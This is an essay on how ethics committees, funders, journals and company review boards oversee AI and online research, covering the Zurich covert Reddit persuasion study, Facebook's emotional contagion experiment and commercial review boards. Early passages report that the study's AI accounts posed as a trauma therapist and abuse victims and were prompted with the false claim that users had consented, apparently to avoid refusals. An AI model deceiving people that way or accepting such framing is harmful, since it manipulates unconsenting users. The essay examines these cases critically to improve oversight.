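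A committee with more technical expertise may not have known much more about the study than the actual one did. According to the moderators, the committee had authorised arguments based on values, and the researchers later switched to personalised ones without consulting it again. The moderators also quote the researchers as citing a provision that lets researchers apply for approval of a group of studies together before all the details are settled.

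The committee called the Reddit study "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible, and comply fully with the platform's rules. The university stressed to 404 Media that such assessments are recommendations with no legal force (*Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*). The committee's rules of procedure, the University of Zurich's *Geschäftsordnung der Ethikkommission der Philosophischen Fakultät der Universität Zürich* (2020), provide for an opinion that is positive, negative, or positive with conditions, but set no penalty for ignoring it.

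The researchers gave a different account of the review, telling forum users that the committee had approved their approach and accepted that asking for consent beforehand was impractical. Both accounts could be true if the committee gave a positive opinion with conditions. But the researchers did not follow the third piece of advice, since the forum bans undisclosed AI and the moderators would have refused permission.

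Responsibility for the experiment is also disputed. The university told Swissinfo that the lead researcher left in September 2024, before starting the experiment, and that nobody at the university took part in it (*How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*). Yet the university gave the principal investigator a formal warning. It had also defended the study to the moderators, calling the risks "minimal" and the insights important (Retraction Watch, *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*, 2025). Zurich's data protection commissioner did not know whether to investigate the university or the individuals.

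### Would an AI expert have changed the outcome?

The committee found the main problem without an AI expert, but it could only advise the researchers to follow the forum's rules. Full compliance would have ended the study before it began. If the committee had been able to require compliance, it could have stopped the experiment without any technical expertise, at least while the lead researcher worked at Zurich. More expertise would only have given it better reasons for advice that the researchers were free to ignore.

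Expertise might still have changed the advice. In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), the Swiss bioethicist Samia Hurst compares the moderators to the head of a school, whom researchers would ask before studying the pupils. Hurst would have required the researchers to get the moderators' permission, explain the deception to participants afterwards and let them withdraw their data. But Hurst might not have foreseen that the AI would pose as a trauma therapist or a victim of abuse, and these impersonations probably made the study more than low-risk.

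Someone who works with language models would have been more likely to foresee that the models would make up personal experiences. People on such forums often argue from experience, and a model trained to imitate their most successful replies will probably do the same with invented ones. A specialist would also have asked to see the models' instructions, and any lay member who read them could then have seen the problem. The instructions for guessing personal details, published by 404 Media, stated that users "have provided informed consent and agreed to donate their data". This was false, and was presumably included so that the model wouldn't refuse the task.

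With that information, the committee might have given a negative opinion. That opinion would not have been binding either, but the researchers cited the committee's approval and its reference number when they wrote to the moderators. Without that approval, the study would have been harder to defend and publish. This is the best reason to think expertise could have made a difference.

However, a specialist can only examine what the applicants have written. If the researchers chose personalised arguments after April 2024, as the moderators say, the instructions may not have existed yet. The University of Zurich's *Tipps zur Erstellung eines Ethik-Antrags* (2025) also tells applicants that the committee checks only minimum ethical standards, and asks them to leave out detailed scientific descriptions. That advice dates from after the experiment, but if the committee worked the same way in 2024,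 a data scientist among its members would have learned little about the software. The rules of procedure already allowed the chair to consult outside experts, so a lack of permission was not the obstacle.

A specialist might also have questioned whether the study had to be done without consent. The Zurich team argued that people behave differently when they know someone is trying to persuade them, so asking for consent would have spoiled the results. Velez and colleagues later built their own platform and tested covert persuasion on people who had signed up and were being paid to use it. Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved support for a basic income by about one percentage point, compared with 21 points for a single openly persuasive conversation. This design is an imperfect substitute because a private assistant differs from a stranger on a forum, and it required a custom-built platform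 and thousands of participants. But a committee that knew such designs were possible could have asked the Zurich team why it had rejected them.

More technical expertise would probably have led the committee to a sharper opinion, and perhaps a negative one, but it probably would not have stopped researchers who were prepared to break the forum's rules to get their results.

### What Zurich changed

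The university promised stricter review and said that the committee would coordinate with online communities before experiments. The form that researchers use to decide whether to apply, the University of Zurich's *Checkliste für die Selbstbeurteilung von Studien auf ethische Unbedenklichkeit* (2026), partly reflects this. It now includes a question about whether a study might conflict with the norms of a platform or group. An earlier checklist that appears to come from the same committee, the Philosophische Fakultät Ethikkommission's *Checkliste für die Selbstbeurteilung von Studien auf ethische Unbedenklichkeit* (2022), has no such question.

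In other respects the new checklist is more lenient. According to its notes, researchers may depart from local guidelines if they weigh and justify doing so. In April 2024 the committee had advised full compliance. On the 2022 checklist, researchers who answered "yes" to any question about risk had to apply for approval, but on the 2026 checklist an application is only "recommended" in that case. None of the 2026 questions mentions AI.

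The committee still accepts applications for groups of studies whose details are not yet fixed. Its guide, the University of Zurich's *Wegeleitung für Ethik-Anträge an die Ethikkommission der Philosophischen Fakultät* (2025), allows these to run for up to four years. Researchers must apply again only if a change turns a "no" on the checklist into a "yes", and they judge for themselves whether it does.

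The switch to personalised arguments might pass that test without a new review. The Reddit study involved people who did not know they were taking part, so the answers about consent and deception would have been "yes" from the start. No question covers software that guesses someone's ethnicity or politics. The researchers would have had to apply again only if they thought the new replies might distress readers or break the forum's norms in some new way, and they believed the replies were harmless.

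The guide requires researchers to tell participants about a deception as soon as they have collected the data, and to get written consent before using anything they recorded covertly. These protections are useful, but they come after the deception, and neither the guide nor the checklist gives the committee the power to stop a study.

### Other bodies with something to withhold

Several other bodies could fill some of these gaps, because each controls something that researchers want.

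| Body | What it can withhold | When it acts | Could it have stopped the Reddit experiment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel tied to a grant | Money | Before the project, then yearly | Only if the researchers needed the grant |
| Data access committee | Records in its own database | Before researchers get the data | No, because the posts were public |
| Conference or journal | Publication | After the research | No, though the prospect of refusal might have deterred it |
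| Forum moderators | Permission to post | Before the study, or once they discover it | Yes, if the researchers had asked and accepted the answer |

Stanford's Ethics and Society Review (ESR) is the most fully developed example of a panel tied to a grant. Bernstein and colleagues, who set it up, describe its first year, which ended in 2021. The process has five steps:

1. Researchers who apply to a Stanford institute for an AI grant attach a statement of the risks to society, to groups within it and to the wider world. They must also name principles that would reduce these risks and show how their design applies them.
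2. The institute chooses the proposals it wants to fund on their merits and sends them to the ESR.
3. At least two panel members read each proposal, one from its broad field and one from a different discipline. They rate their concern from 1 to 5, and the panel meets to discuss the most worrying cases.
4. The researchers receive anonymous comments. The panel recommends some projects immediately and asks the other teams to respond.
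5. The panel sends its recommendation to the institute, which makes the final decision and releases no money until the process is complete.

The panel reviewed 41 proposals, six for large grants and 35 for small ones. It asked for a response from all six large projects and ten of the small ones, and eventually supported all 41.

One large project was to build AI tutors. The panel pointed out that software rewarded for keeping students engaged might concentrate on those who were likely to stay anyway, and neglect poorer students, who drop out more often. Obermeyer and colleagues found a similar fault in health care, where an algorithm's target differed from its users' real aim. The tutoring researchers promised to work with experts in educational equity and to test the tutors on diverse groups. An IRB might have looked only at the risks to the students in the trials.

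The panel achieved less with a project on sensors that detect stress at work. An oppressive employer could use the sensors to monitor staff, but the researchers' response was mostly about protecting data. The panel accepted their promise to explain the sensor's privacy features in all their papers, but a company that copies the sensor can ignore those papers.

Bernstein and colleagues surveyed the leaders of the 35 small projects and received 23 replies. Of these respondents, 58% thought the ESR had influenced their project's design, and all were willing to submit again. If the ESR influenced none of the 12 projects whose leaders did not reply, the overall share would be just under 40%. The unanimous willingness to submit again is less impressive than it looks, because anyone who refused would give up the chance of a grant, and some applicants had chosen this grant because of the ESR. The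 survey is good evidence that researchers tolerate such a review but weaker evidence that it improves their work, and it can't show whether any project did less harm.

The ESR addresses most of the limits on ethics committees. It covers studies with no human subjects, mainly considers long-range effects, and has its panel review each project again when the researchers submit their yearly grant report. But it controls only one source of money. A team that expects trouble can apply elsewhere or do without a grant, since some studies, such as posting AI-written replies on a forum, cost little. The ESR would also be hard to expand. Two readers for each of 41 proposals means 82 readings a year by professors with other jobs, and a university with 1,000 AI projects would need 2,000.

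### Data access committees

Some writers on research ethics would give part of the task of reviewing AI research to data access committees, which decide who may use a research database and for what purpose. Researchers often have to apply to one of these committees for de-identified health records, even when their study does not need ethics review. Supporters argue that data access committees also have technical expertise and experience of governing data, and that many already restrict or flag politically or culturally controversial uses. Extending their duties could therefore be quicker than waiting for regulators to reform ethics committees.

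Such a committee could ask whether a model will work worse for some patients, or whether a company will end up controlling a diagnostic test built from public records. If the answer is unsatisfactory, it could refuse access to the data, so it has more power over an anonymous data set than most ethics committees do.

The supporters concede that data access committees may underestimate or fail to recognise harm to groups. They therefore want independent ethicists to join, along with patients or members of the public who have an equal say in decisions. They also admit that some committees consist of only one or two people from the research group that manages the data, who would have a conflict of interest. Funders could set up a central committee to serve these research groups, or applicants could obtain an independent ethics review first.

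Someone who manages a database may be very good at judging whether a user could re-identify patients, but may never have calculated how many of a model's alerts are false. Database committees that took on ethical review would need to check which of these skills their members have. They would also have authority only over their own databases. A hospital that trains a model on its own records may not need their approval, and people who collect data from the web don't need it.

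### Conferences, journals and funders

Some AI conferences, including NeurIPS, have required authors to discuss the ethics or social impact of their work. Bernstein and colleagues object that this discussion comes at the end of a project, when researchers have already chosen their data and methods.

Journals and funders have more power over researchers because they can demand proof of ethics review. If either requires it, Zurich's committee will review a study that would otherwise be exempt. But a journal sees the work only after any harm to participants has happened, and proof of approval gives little assurance that a study was harmless. Retraction Watch describes researchers who reported having ethical approval but retracted their paper after it distressed the community they had studied.

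Refusing to publish may also withhold valuable findings. The Zurich committee told the moderators that it could not forbid publication, and the university considered suppression out of proportion to the value of the findings. The moderators replied that publication would encourage others to experiment on people without consent. Both arguments have some force, and it would be better to decide whether such work can be published before anyone begins it. If journals announced that they would reject any experiment that broke a community's rules without its permission, researchers would have less reason to start one.

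### Widening the committee's own remit

Regulators could also change what ethics committees review. Friesen and colleagues would use risk and uncertainty to decide which research needs review, but WHO warns that a wider remit could overwhelm committees.

The two positions conflict less if committees can give up some of their present work. Suppose a university has 400 projects a year that involve people or their data. The committee now reviews 150, and the other 250 are exempt or outside the rules. Under a trigger based on risk, it adds 25 of the 250 and drops 60 harmless interview studies, so it reviews 115. But if each interview study takes two hours to review and each risky AI study takes eight, the committee saves 120 hours and spends another 200. WHO's concern about the workload would be justified even though the number of reviews had fallen.

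Somebody would also have to sort the 400 projects. If researchers sort their own, they may overlook risks or play them down. An administrator would need to know enough about AI to recognise a dangerous project from a short description. A wider remit therefore makes technical expertise more important, because the committee would need it to choose cases as well as judge them.

For US boards, a new trigger would achieve little unless regulators also revised the clause on long-range effects. Otherwise a board might receive a study because the resulting tool could be dangerous, then have to disregard that danger in its decision. Revising the clause would bring back the risk that members block research for political reasons. Regulators could reduce that risk by letting boards demand precautions against foreseeable misuse but not refuse a study on those grounds alone. The ESR works similarly, treating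 a recommendation against funding as a last resort.

A new trigger would not have helped in Zurich, where the committee did review the study. The other reform Friesen emphasised, clear authority over approval, fits that case better. A binding decision, if it still applied after the lead researcher left, would have obliged the researchers to follow the forum's rules or drop the experiment. But a university can give its committee authority only over its own research, not over companies that experiment on their users, as Facebook did when it altered people's news feeds to study their moods.

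## Why is a company's own ethics committee in a conflict of interest?

A company's own ethics committee has a conflict of interest because the company that wants the research also controls the reviewers. When an American company pays for its own experiment on people, federal law often doesn't require a committee to review it, because the study falls outside both the Common Rule and the FDA's rules. For example, a company probably doesn't need outside review to test whether changing a chatbot's tone makes lonely users talk to it for longer, unless it takes federal money or presents the chatbot as a treatment. Some companies have set up their own committees anyway, including Facebook, which announced its committee after an experiment on its users' emotions caused an outcry.

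### Nearly 700,000 news feeds

In *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*, Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014) tested whether people catch moods from what their friends write online. Kramer worked at Facebook, and the other two were at Cornell University during the experiment. For a week in January 2012, Facebook altered the stream of friends' posts, called the News Feed, for 689,003 people who used the site in English, without their knowledge.

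Software classed a post as positive if it contained at least one positive word from a standard list, and as negative if it contained at least one negative word. One group of users saw fewer positive posts and another saw fewer negative ones. Each time a user loaded the feed, every post of the relevant kind had a 10% to 90% chance of being left out, depending on the user's ID number. The omitted posts stayed visible on the friends' own pages.

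Each group had its own control group, which lost a similar number of posts at random. The controls had to differ because 46.8% of posts contained positive words and only 22.4% contained negative ones. A user who lost a tenth of the positive posts lost 4.68% of the whole feed, so the matching control user lost 4.68% of all posts.

The researchers then counted the emotional words in more than 3 million posts that the users themselves wrote. The table gives the change compared with the control group, in percentage points of all words written.

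| Posts withheld | Positive words | Negative words |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | −0.10 | +0.04 |
| Negative | +0.06 | −0.07 |

Users who saw fewer positive posts wrote about one fewer positive word per thousand. Kramer and colleagues acknowledged that the effects were small, but calculated that at Facebook's size in early 2013 even the smallest would have corresponded to hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day. Users who saw fewer positive posts also wrote 3.3% fewer words overall, which is useful for Facebook to know because it depends on what people post.

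These averages are poor evidence that the experiment was safe. A post that said "not happy" would presumably have counted as positive, and a sad word does not mean that its writer is depressed. With about 155,000 people in each group, an average could also hide serious distress in a few. The researchers mention only that participants had to use Facebook in English, and critics objected that children and adolescents could have been included. A reviewer who understood the design might have asked why some people should lose up to 90% of their friends' positive posts, and who would notice if one of them became unwell.

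### Why no committee stopped it

The researchers treated users' agreement to Facebook's Data Use Policy, which everyone accepts on joining, as informed consent. Cornell's IRB decided the project fell outside its programme because Facebook had conducted the experiment for internal purposes.

After the outcry, Verma, editor-in-chief of the journal that had published the study, wrote in *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* that Facebook, as a private company, had no obligation to follow the Common Rule when it collected the data, and that the rule did not prevent the researchers from using them. The journal's policy requires adherence to the Common Rule, but its editors had considered the article fit to publish. Verma was still concerned that Facebook might not have followed the principles of obtaining informed consent and letting participants opt out.

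Ferretti, Ienca and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics review of big data research*, give two legal reasons why the Facebook study escaped review. It was privately funded, and the researchers analysed data considered non-identifiable without dealing directly with the people studied. The second reason fits Cornell's researchers better than Facebook, which changed what each person saw. It is an awkward fit even for Cornell's researchers, because the study's own article credits all three researchers with designing the experiment, though only Kramer, of Facebook, with carrying it out. University researchers could thus help plan an experiment on people without review by their university's board, because a company ran it.

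All three declared that they had no conflict of interest, although one of them worked for the company whose product they had tested.

Opinions on Facebook's experiment varied. Ferretti and colleagues report that both the public and experts thought a responsible committee would have rejected it. *Research Ethical Norms, Guidance and the Internet* cites Meyer, one of those who found it morally acceptable and wanted more like it, and Recuber, who opposed this view. In the experiment's defence, Facebook's software always chooses which posts people see, and the company constantly tests new ways of choosing. If Facebook had made the same change for everyone without measuring the result, nobody would have called it research or learned whether it did harm.

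### What Facebook set up

Facebook's chief technology officer responded in October 2014 with *Research at Facebook* (Schroepfer, 2014). He accepted that the company should have considered studying the question without an experiment, had a wider and more senior group review the plan, and explained the research better. He did not mention asking users for consent.

Facebook introduced new guidelines, training and a review panel. Researchers would need extra review if they studied a particular group of people or deeply personal content such as emotions, or if they worked with academics. The panel included senior researchers and people from the engineering, legal, privacy and policy teams. Fortune's *Facebook changing research methods after controversial mood study* (2014) described its members as employees, and The Christian Science Monitor's *After controversy, Facebook promises stricter scrutiny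 over research* noted that Schroepfer gave no further details about the guidelines.

A 2014 commentary from Harvard's Petrie-Flom Center asked whether the lawyers and policy staff had any training in research ethics, and whether a data scientist could appeal an arbitrary refusal. It also warned that companies might be copying a flawed system, since academic boards sometimes approve bad studies and block good ones.

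According to *Research review at Facebook* (Jackman, 2016), which the company published two years later, an employee first proposed a study to a research lead with expertise in the field and training in research ethics. The lead could quickly approve routine product tests, such as changing a button's colour. Studies of particular groups or deeply personal topics went to five people with experience in research, ethics, law and policy, who sometimes consulted outsiders. These studies could begin only if the whole group agreed. Formally, this rule is stricter than that of a US board, which needs only a majority. Facebook's process also covered internal tests that no university board would review.

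Jackman wrote that Facebook's review group had to find clear benefits "to Facebook, our community, and our society". The company's own benefit is listed first, although a US institutional review board's criteria do not include benefit to the institution.

The research lead also decided which studies were routine. Kramer and colleagues had described their experiment partly as a test of whether emotional posts are more engaging. If another team withheld the same posts but counted clicks instead of emotional words, users would have the same experience, but a lead could plausibly treat the study as routine, like a test of button colours.

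### Committees at other companies

Microsoft Research started an ethics review programme in 2013, before the Facebook study appeared, and Google DeepMind established a committee in 2019 (McKee, 2023). McKee, a DeepMind researcher, calls independent review imperative in the guidelines *Human Participants in AI Research*, and holds that reviewers should not stand to gain financially from the results. Many technology companies pay their staff partly in shares, so a committee of employees may struggle to meet that standard.

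An earlier case involving DeepMind shows why a company might need such a committee. According to Ferretti and colleagues, Britain's National Health Service gave DeepMind 1.6 million pieces of identifiable patient data in 2015 without the patients' consent or an ethics review. They describe the transfer as legal, but in 2017 the British data protection regulator ruled that the hospital trust involved had not complied with data protection law.

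Ferretti and colleagues leave open whether companies create their own ethics committees to fill gaps in the law or for "ethics washing", a show of ethics meant to improve the company's image. Outsiders can learn little about this from published research. McKee used a language model to check 9,556 papers from two large AI conferences and found 838 whose authors had collected new data from people. Only about a quarter of these reported an independent ethics review, with 54% doing so at one conference and 10% at the other. Some of the remaining studies may have had a review that their papers didn't mention, and the figures don't separate companies from universities.

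It can be hard to tell whether a company's committee still exists. No general rule requires a company to announce that its committee has stopped meeting, or to publish what the committee rejects. Jackman's 2016 description and McKee's 2023 list are therefore weak evidence of how Meta (Facebook's parent company), Microsoft or Google DeepMind review research in 2026.

### What the company controls

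A company chooses the members of its committee and can replace those who cause trouble, so it can influence their decisions without telling anyone how to vote. A reviewer who hopes for promotion, owns shares and eats lunch with the research team knows which answer the company would prefer, and may sincerely come to think a risk is small. Outside members depend on the company less, but it still selects them. The Ada Lovelace Institute found that many companies also bind outside experts to strict non-disclosure agreements. If the company ignores an expert's advice, the expert may be unable to warn anyone else.

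The company also controls what the committee knows. Unlike a university board, an internal committee may be unable to hold up a study until it gets an answer, for instance when it asks for the results of an unfavourable test but a senior manager wants to launch a product. Participants could also inform the committee, but McKee points out that companies studying advanced language models may ask them to sign confidentiality agreements. Even if the agreement permits reports of harm, its legal language may frighten participants into silence.

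A company can disregard its ethics committee's advice. In 2022 the outside ethics board of Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, voted 8 to 4 against a limited police trial of Taser-armed drones. A few weeks later, after a mass shooting at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced that it would develop such drones for schools. Nine of the board's 12 members resigned, and Axon paused the project. The members had understood the technology well enough to object to it, but their vote didn't bind the company, and their public resignations apparently had more effect.

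A company can also close its ethics body. In March 2019 Google announced an outside council of eight people to advise it on AI. More than 2,000 employees demanded the removal of one member, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, mainly because of her views on transgender people and immigrants. Google dissolved the council little more than a week after announcing it, before it had met. Google was responding to its staff's objections to a member, not silencing critics, but the case shows that such a body has little protection when it becomes inconvenient. The Google council and the Axon board advised on products and policy and were not research ethics committees, but a company has the same powers over a committee that reviews its research.

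### Biased decisions and missing questions

A company can cause as much harm by seldom consulting fair reviewers as by having reviewers who are too lenient, which is what people usually mean by a conflict of interest.

Suppose a company plans 100 risky experiments in a year. Its research leads recognise 40 of them as risky and refer them to a scrupulous committee, which stops or changes 90% of them, or 36 experiments. A second company with the same number of risky experiments refers all 100 to a lenient committee, which stops or changes only 50. The second committee is clearly biased, but it prevents more harm than the first.

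The two faults also leave different evidence. Someone reading the first committee's minutes would find careful discussions and firm decisions, and might conclude that the system worked, because the 60 missing experiments would not appear there. To find them, an investigator would have to compare the committee's list with everything the company had tested on its users.

Technical expertise matters whether or not the committee is independent. A research lead who doesn't understand a model may sincerely classify a dangerous experiment as routine, and the committee's independence would not correct that mistake. If a reviewer understands the model, they at least know what risk the company is taking, even if they are lenient.

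### Boards for hire

Companies that must have a review, for instance to test a new drug, can pay an independent institutional review board (IRB), which belongs to no university or hospital. The US Government Accountability Office's *Institutional Review Boards* (2023) found that independent boards made up only 2% of American IRBs in 2021 but reviewed 48% of the drug research in FDA data, up from 25% in 2012. The pandemic may have inflated the 48% figure, because universities and hospitals had restricted other research. WCG and Advarra, two companies with private equity owners, handled about 92% of the drug research that independent boards reviewed in 2021. WCG also helped write the MRCT framework for reviewing AI research.

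An independent board wants repeat business, even though it has no stake in a particular drug. IFP argues that if university researchers could choose among accredited boards, the slow ones would have to improve. But customers may also choose a board for its leniency, and trial participants have no say in the choice.

In 2009, GAO tested this danger by submitting a protocol for a made-up medical device to three independent boards. One board approved it and later closed. Three boards are too few to show how common such failures are, and GAO did not submit the protocol to university boards for comparison. But a sponsor needs only one approval. If each board had a two-in-three chance of rejecting a bad study and decided independently, a sponsor who could try all three would have about a 70% chance of getting at least one approval.

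The investigators also registered a fictitious board with OHRP. Officials replied that they had never intended registration as a check on quality, and OHRP later added a warning to its website saying so.

More recent evidence concerns who owns the boards. A New York Times investigation from October 2025, reprinted in Swissinfo's *How private equity oversees the ethics of drug research*, found that the drug company Novo Nordisk hired WCG to review 17 trials between 2012 and late 2019. Novo's parent company then bought a stake in WCG. Over the next six years, Novo used WCG for at least 46 trials, an increase from about two a year to nearly eight. This doesn't prove that the investment influenced Novo's choice, because Novo was also running many trials of semaglutide, the drug in Ozempic, in those years, and independent boards were gaining customers generally. It also doesn't show how strictly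 WCG reviewed the trials. WCG has denied a conflict and says it separates its ethics reviews from its commercial interests, but it earns more from helping drug companies run trials than from reviewing them.

Three former Advarra employees told the newspaper that the company set quotas for processing consent forms. Advarra denied this and said it had recommended changes to the vast majority of protocols. The newspaper also described a trial Advarra had approved, in which 274 volunteers were genetically predisposed to brain injury from the drug. The protocol specified that they would not be told their test results, and two of them died. This is a serious failure to inform people, but committees outside the United States had approved the same protocol, so commercial pressure may not explain it.

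Two independent boards told GAO that final approval took them about three weeks, while two boards at other institutions took about 18 weeks. The independent boards may be faster because their reviewers hurry, or because they have paid members who meet several times a week instead of volunteers who meet once a month. Most of the 11 experts GAO interviewed worried that private equity might make boards less attentive to harm, but nobody has measured whether it does.

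The federal rules on members' conflicts of interest do not require boards to manage conflicts that arise from their owners' business. Ten of the 11 boards in GAO's sample had procedures for managing them anyway. Some independent boards forbid members to own shares in the company and keep sales staff away from meetings. These precautions are sensible, but some experts told GAO that there is no evidence they lead to more ethical decisions.

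Federal inspections are unlikely to make up for this conflict of interest. The FDA inspected an average of 133 boards a year between 2010 and 2021, and OHRP aims for three or four routine inspections a year. The country has about 2,300 boards, so the average board could expect an inspection about once every 17 years. *Institutional Review Board (IRB) Accountability and Oversight*, a July 2026 brief from the US philanthropy Arnold Ventures, adds that inspectors mostly check procedures. A board could pass an inspection while approving studies that put people at unreasonable risk.

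### What company reviewers can do better

Company committees have advantages, particularly for AI. The Ada Lovelace Institute found that many were better resourced than academic committees, and that some had experimented with considering a project's wider effects on society. McKee notes that a researcher's close colleagues often know what the newest models can do, while institutional committees may not. A company's reviewers can ask those colleagues and examine models closed to outsiders.

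A company's own reviewers can also act during an experiment, which a university board can rarely do. A well-placed reviewer at Facebook could have asked engineers to withhold at most 10% of emotional posts, started with 1,000 adult users, and checked the results before including anyone else.

Some academic bodies would also like to work this way. In 2022 the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, was planning to have reviewers follow projects from the first design to publication, in frequent contact with the researchers. The Ada Lovelace Institute points out that this requires practising researchers as reviewers, permanent expert staff, and someone with the authority to refuse a project that already has funding. A large technology company can easily afford the reviewers and staff, but giving someone that authority is harder because the company may lose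 a product if a project is refused.

Close involvement also makes it harder to be impartial. A reviewer who has spent six months improving an experiment will find it difficult to conclude that it should never have started. Ferretti and colleagues cite research suggesting that a committee is more likely to approve a study if one of its members comes from the same field as the researchers. That member may understand the work better or may simply favour it, and most members of a company committee come from the researchers' field.

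Universities also have a financial interest in research. They depend partly on research grants, accept gifts from companies that sponsor trials, and sometimes profit from drugs their own staff invented. Members of their review boards can have personal conflicts too. In a 2015 study that GAO cites, a quarter of the academic board members who reported conflicts had voted on studies in which they had one. Anyone who distrusts every company committee because its employer benefits from research would be inconsistent to trust every university board.

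The conflicts differ mainly in what happens when reviewers refuse a study. The table covers the case where federal rules apply to the first two kinds of board but not to the company's research.

| Reviewer | What its owner wants | What can follow a refusal | Who inspects it |
|---|---|---|---|
| University board | Grants, patents and prestige | University officials cannot approve the study | OHRP or the FDA, rarely |
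| Independent board | Fees and returning customers | The sponsor cannot overrule it but may try another board | OHRP or the FDA, rarely |
| Company committee | A better product, more users or a publication | The company can go ahead, unless it has bound itself not to | Nobody, unless the company invites them |

Facebook's requirement that all five reviewers agree was such a limit, but the company had written the rule and could change it.

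## What would make company committees independent and accountable?

A company can choose the reviewers on its ethics committee, pay them, decide which studies they see, overrule them and keep all of this secret. Most proposed remedies would take away only one or two of these powers.

### Published membership and decisions

A company could publish its committee members' names, their financial ties to the company and a summary of every decision. Outsiders could then check whether any member knows how to test a model, whether the committee has ever refused a study and whether it still meets.

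Publishing the committee's members and decisions would end the secrecy, but the company could still fill the committee with its own managers. The decisions would also be hard to interpret, since a committee that refuses 2% of studies may be lax or may receive good proposals. The company would also need to publish how many experiments it ran on its users and how many it sent to the committee, because the published decisions would omit experiments classed as routine.

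WHO wants commercial developers of health AI to be fully transparent with information that helps committees assess their research. It suggests national or regional bodies to make reporting easier, and outside monitoring to check that companies comply. These measures would help reviewers but would not necessarily inform the public.

### Binding authority

If the committee's decisions are binding, managers must satisfy the committee or drop their studies. The company could enforce this through the software that runs its experiments, by blocking any study classed as risky until the committee approves it.

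The company could still take the authority back. A rule in its charter would be safer than an internal policy, because changing the charter would normally require a shareholder vote, though this adds little protection where a founder controls most of the votes. A company that can't overrule its committee also has more reason to appoint lenient members or send them fewer studies.

*Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) proposes a formal veto to stop military and other abusive uses of AI research, not experiments on people. Its mathematical model assumes that everyone obeys the veto, so it is no evidence that a veto works. A company committee could still borrow the paper's provisions for appeals and for protecting people who use the veto from retaliation.

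### Boards that review algorithms

The best evidence on how such authority works inside organisations comes from boards that review algorithms, not from boards that review studies on people. For *Investigating Algorithm Review Boards for Organizational Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2024), Hadley, Blatecky and Comfort contacted 35 people who worked with AI or data science and interviewed 17 of them between July and September 2023. Eight of the 17 had such a board at their organisation. Five of the eight boards could stop an algorithm: both in finance and three of the four in health. The boards at a technology company and a government body could only advise.

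Interviewees were asked what makes internal oversight of AI succeed and what hinders it. The table lists their most common answers and some others that bear on independence.

| Helps | People | Hinders | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fit with existing oversight, such as risk management | 10 | Conflict with profit | 13 |
| Support from leaders | 6 | Monitoring tools already in use | 7 |
| Willing developers | 6 | Holding people responsible | 6 |
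| A culture used to regulation | 6 | Oversight used as marketing | 4 |

These are opinions about AI oversight in general, from people the researchers chose for their practical experience. None of them could name a threshold for a successful board. Some boards counted reviews or approvals, and one in finance took the absence of public failures as a sign of success. Hadley and colleagues conclude that review boards are among the more effective forms of internal oversight, but they did not measure whether boards with binding authority prevent more harm than advisory ones.

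Support from leaders is also a doubtful basis for independence. The researchers paraphrased one interviewee as saying, "If your boss cares, you care." A board that works because the boss cares may stop working under a different boss, and three interviewees feared that internal oversight would be vulnerable in an economic downturn. Finance and health companies also answer to strong regulators, which may explain their boards' authority better than the boards' design does.

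### Outside members and independent money

Outside members are more independent if they don't need the company's goodwill. They could serve a single four-year term, own no shares in the company and lose their seats only for misconduct. Axon's outside advisers had to resign to make their protest felt, which members can do only once. To give members another way to protest, their contracts could let them say publicly that the company had ignored their advice, while still protecting trade secrets.

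The number of outsiders needed to block a study depends on the committee's voting rule. At Facebook, where all five reviewers had to agree, one outsider could have done so. A committee of five that decides by majority would need three. The company would still choose the outsiders unless another body, such as a university or a patients' organisation, nominated them. The outsiders would also depend on the company's staff for information, so they would need a right to see test results and question the engineers.

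Independent funding prevents the company from punishing a refusal by cutting the committee's budget. Several companies could pay fixed sums into a fund run by an outside body, which would pay reviewers the same whether or not they approved a study. The fund could also assign studies to commercial boards at random, so that a company couldn't keep returning to the most lenient one. But a company could leave a voluntary fund, and a reviewer might still hope for a job at the company later. Independent funding also wouldn't help reviewers find an experiment that nobody had told them about.

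### Outside auditors and government inspectors

An outside auditor could look for those missing experiments. In the earlier example, the company's research leads referred only 40 of its 100 risky experiments to the committee. If the company also ran 9,900 harmless experiments and referred none of them, an auditor who picked 200 of the 9,960 unreferred experiments at random would have about a 70% chance of finding at least one of the 60 risky ones. With 500, the chance would be about 95%.

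The auditor would need a complete list of experiments and enough technical knowledge to recognise a dangerous one. The company would normally choose and pay the auditor, who would then have the same conflict of interest as the committee. In interviews by Hadley and colleagues, only people in finance reported that their organisations used outside audits. Four interviewees said nobody had defined what an effective audit of AI would be, and one complained that audits are useless when lawyers keep them confidential.

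WHO proposes that governments ensure that company committees and privately funded ones judge independently and uphold international ethics standards. An inspector whom the company neither chooses nor pays would avoid the auditor's conflict of interest. However, the proposal covers only health research and does not specify who would inspect, how often, or what would happen to a company that failed. Federal inspections of American boards are already rare, so the proposal would achieve little in the United States without more inspectors.

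Inspectors would also need technical expertise. New Zealand's public health system has a national group that reviews proposals to use its data for AI or to introduce AI tools. The group includes technical, legal, ethical, Māori and patient perspectives, and an internal laboratory can test existing tools for accuracy and bias. The group once considered a model to predict whether patients would die within six months, for use in decisions about assisted dying. The model seemed feasible and potentially accurate, but the group raised concerns about who would see the prediction and whether doctors would come to rely on it.

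A company needs this group's support because the health system controls the data and the hospitals, but it does not need that support to experiment on its own users. WHO suggests that governments could extend public oversight by revising data protection law so that commercial research on health data that are not anonymous may lose its research exemption and have to go to an ethics committee. Whether a committee reviews research on users' conversations with a chatbot about loneliness could then depend on whether those conversations count as health data.

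### One chatbot study, two committees

Suppose a company wants to test whether a warmer tone makes lonely people use its companion chatbot for longer. Software will select 20,000 adults whose messages suggest loneliness. For four weeks, half of them will get a chatbot that says it missed them and asks them to stay when they try to leave. The company will compare how many minutes a day the two groups spend with the chatbot, and doesn't plan to tell anyone about the experiment.

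Imagine that the same people review this plan on two different committees. A psychologist worries that some users will withdraw from friends and family. A data scientist points out that the comparison could miss serious harm. If one user in 1,000 normally has a mental health crisis in any four weeks, about 10 of the 10,000 users with the ordinary chatbot will have one. Fifteen crises in the other group would be a 50% increase, but a difference of five crises could easily be due to chance.

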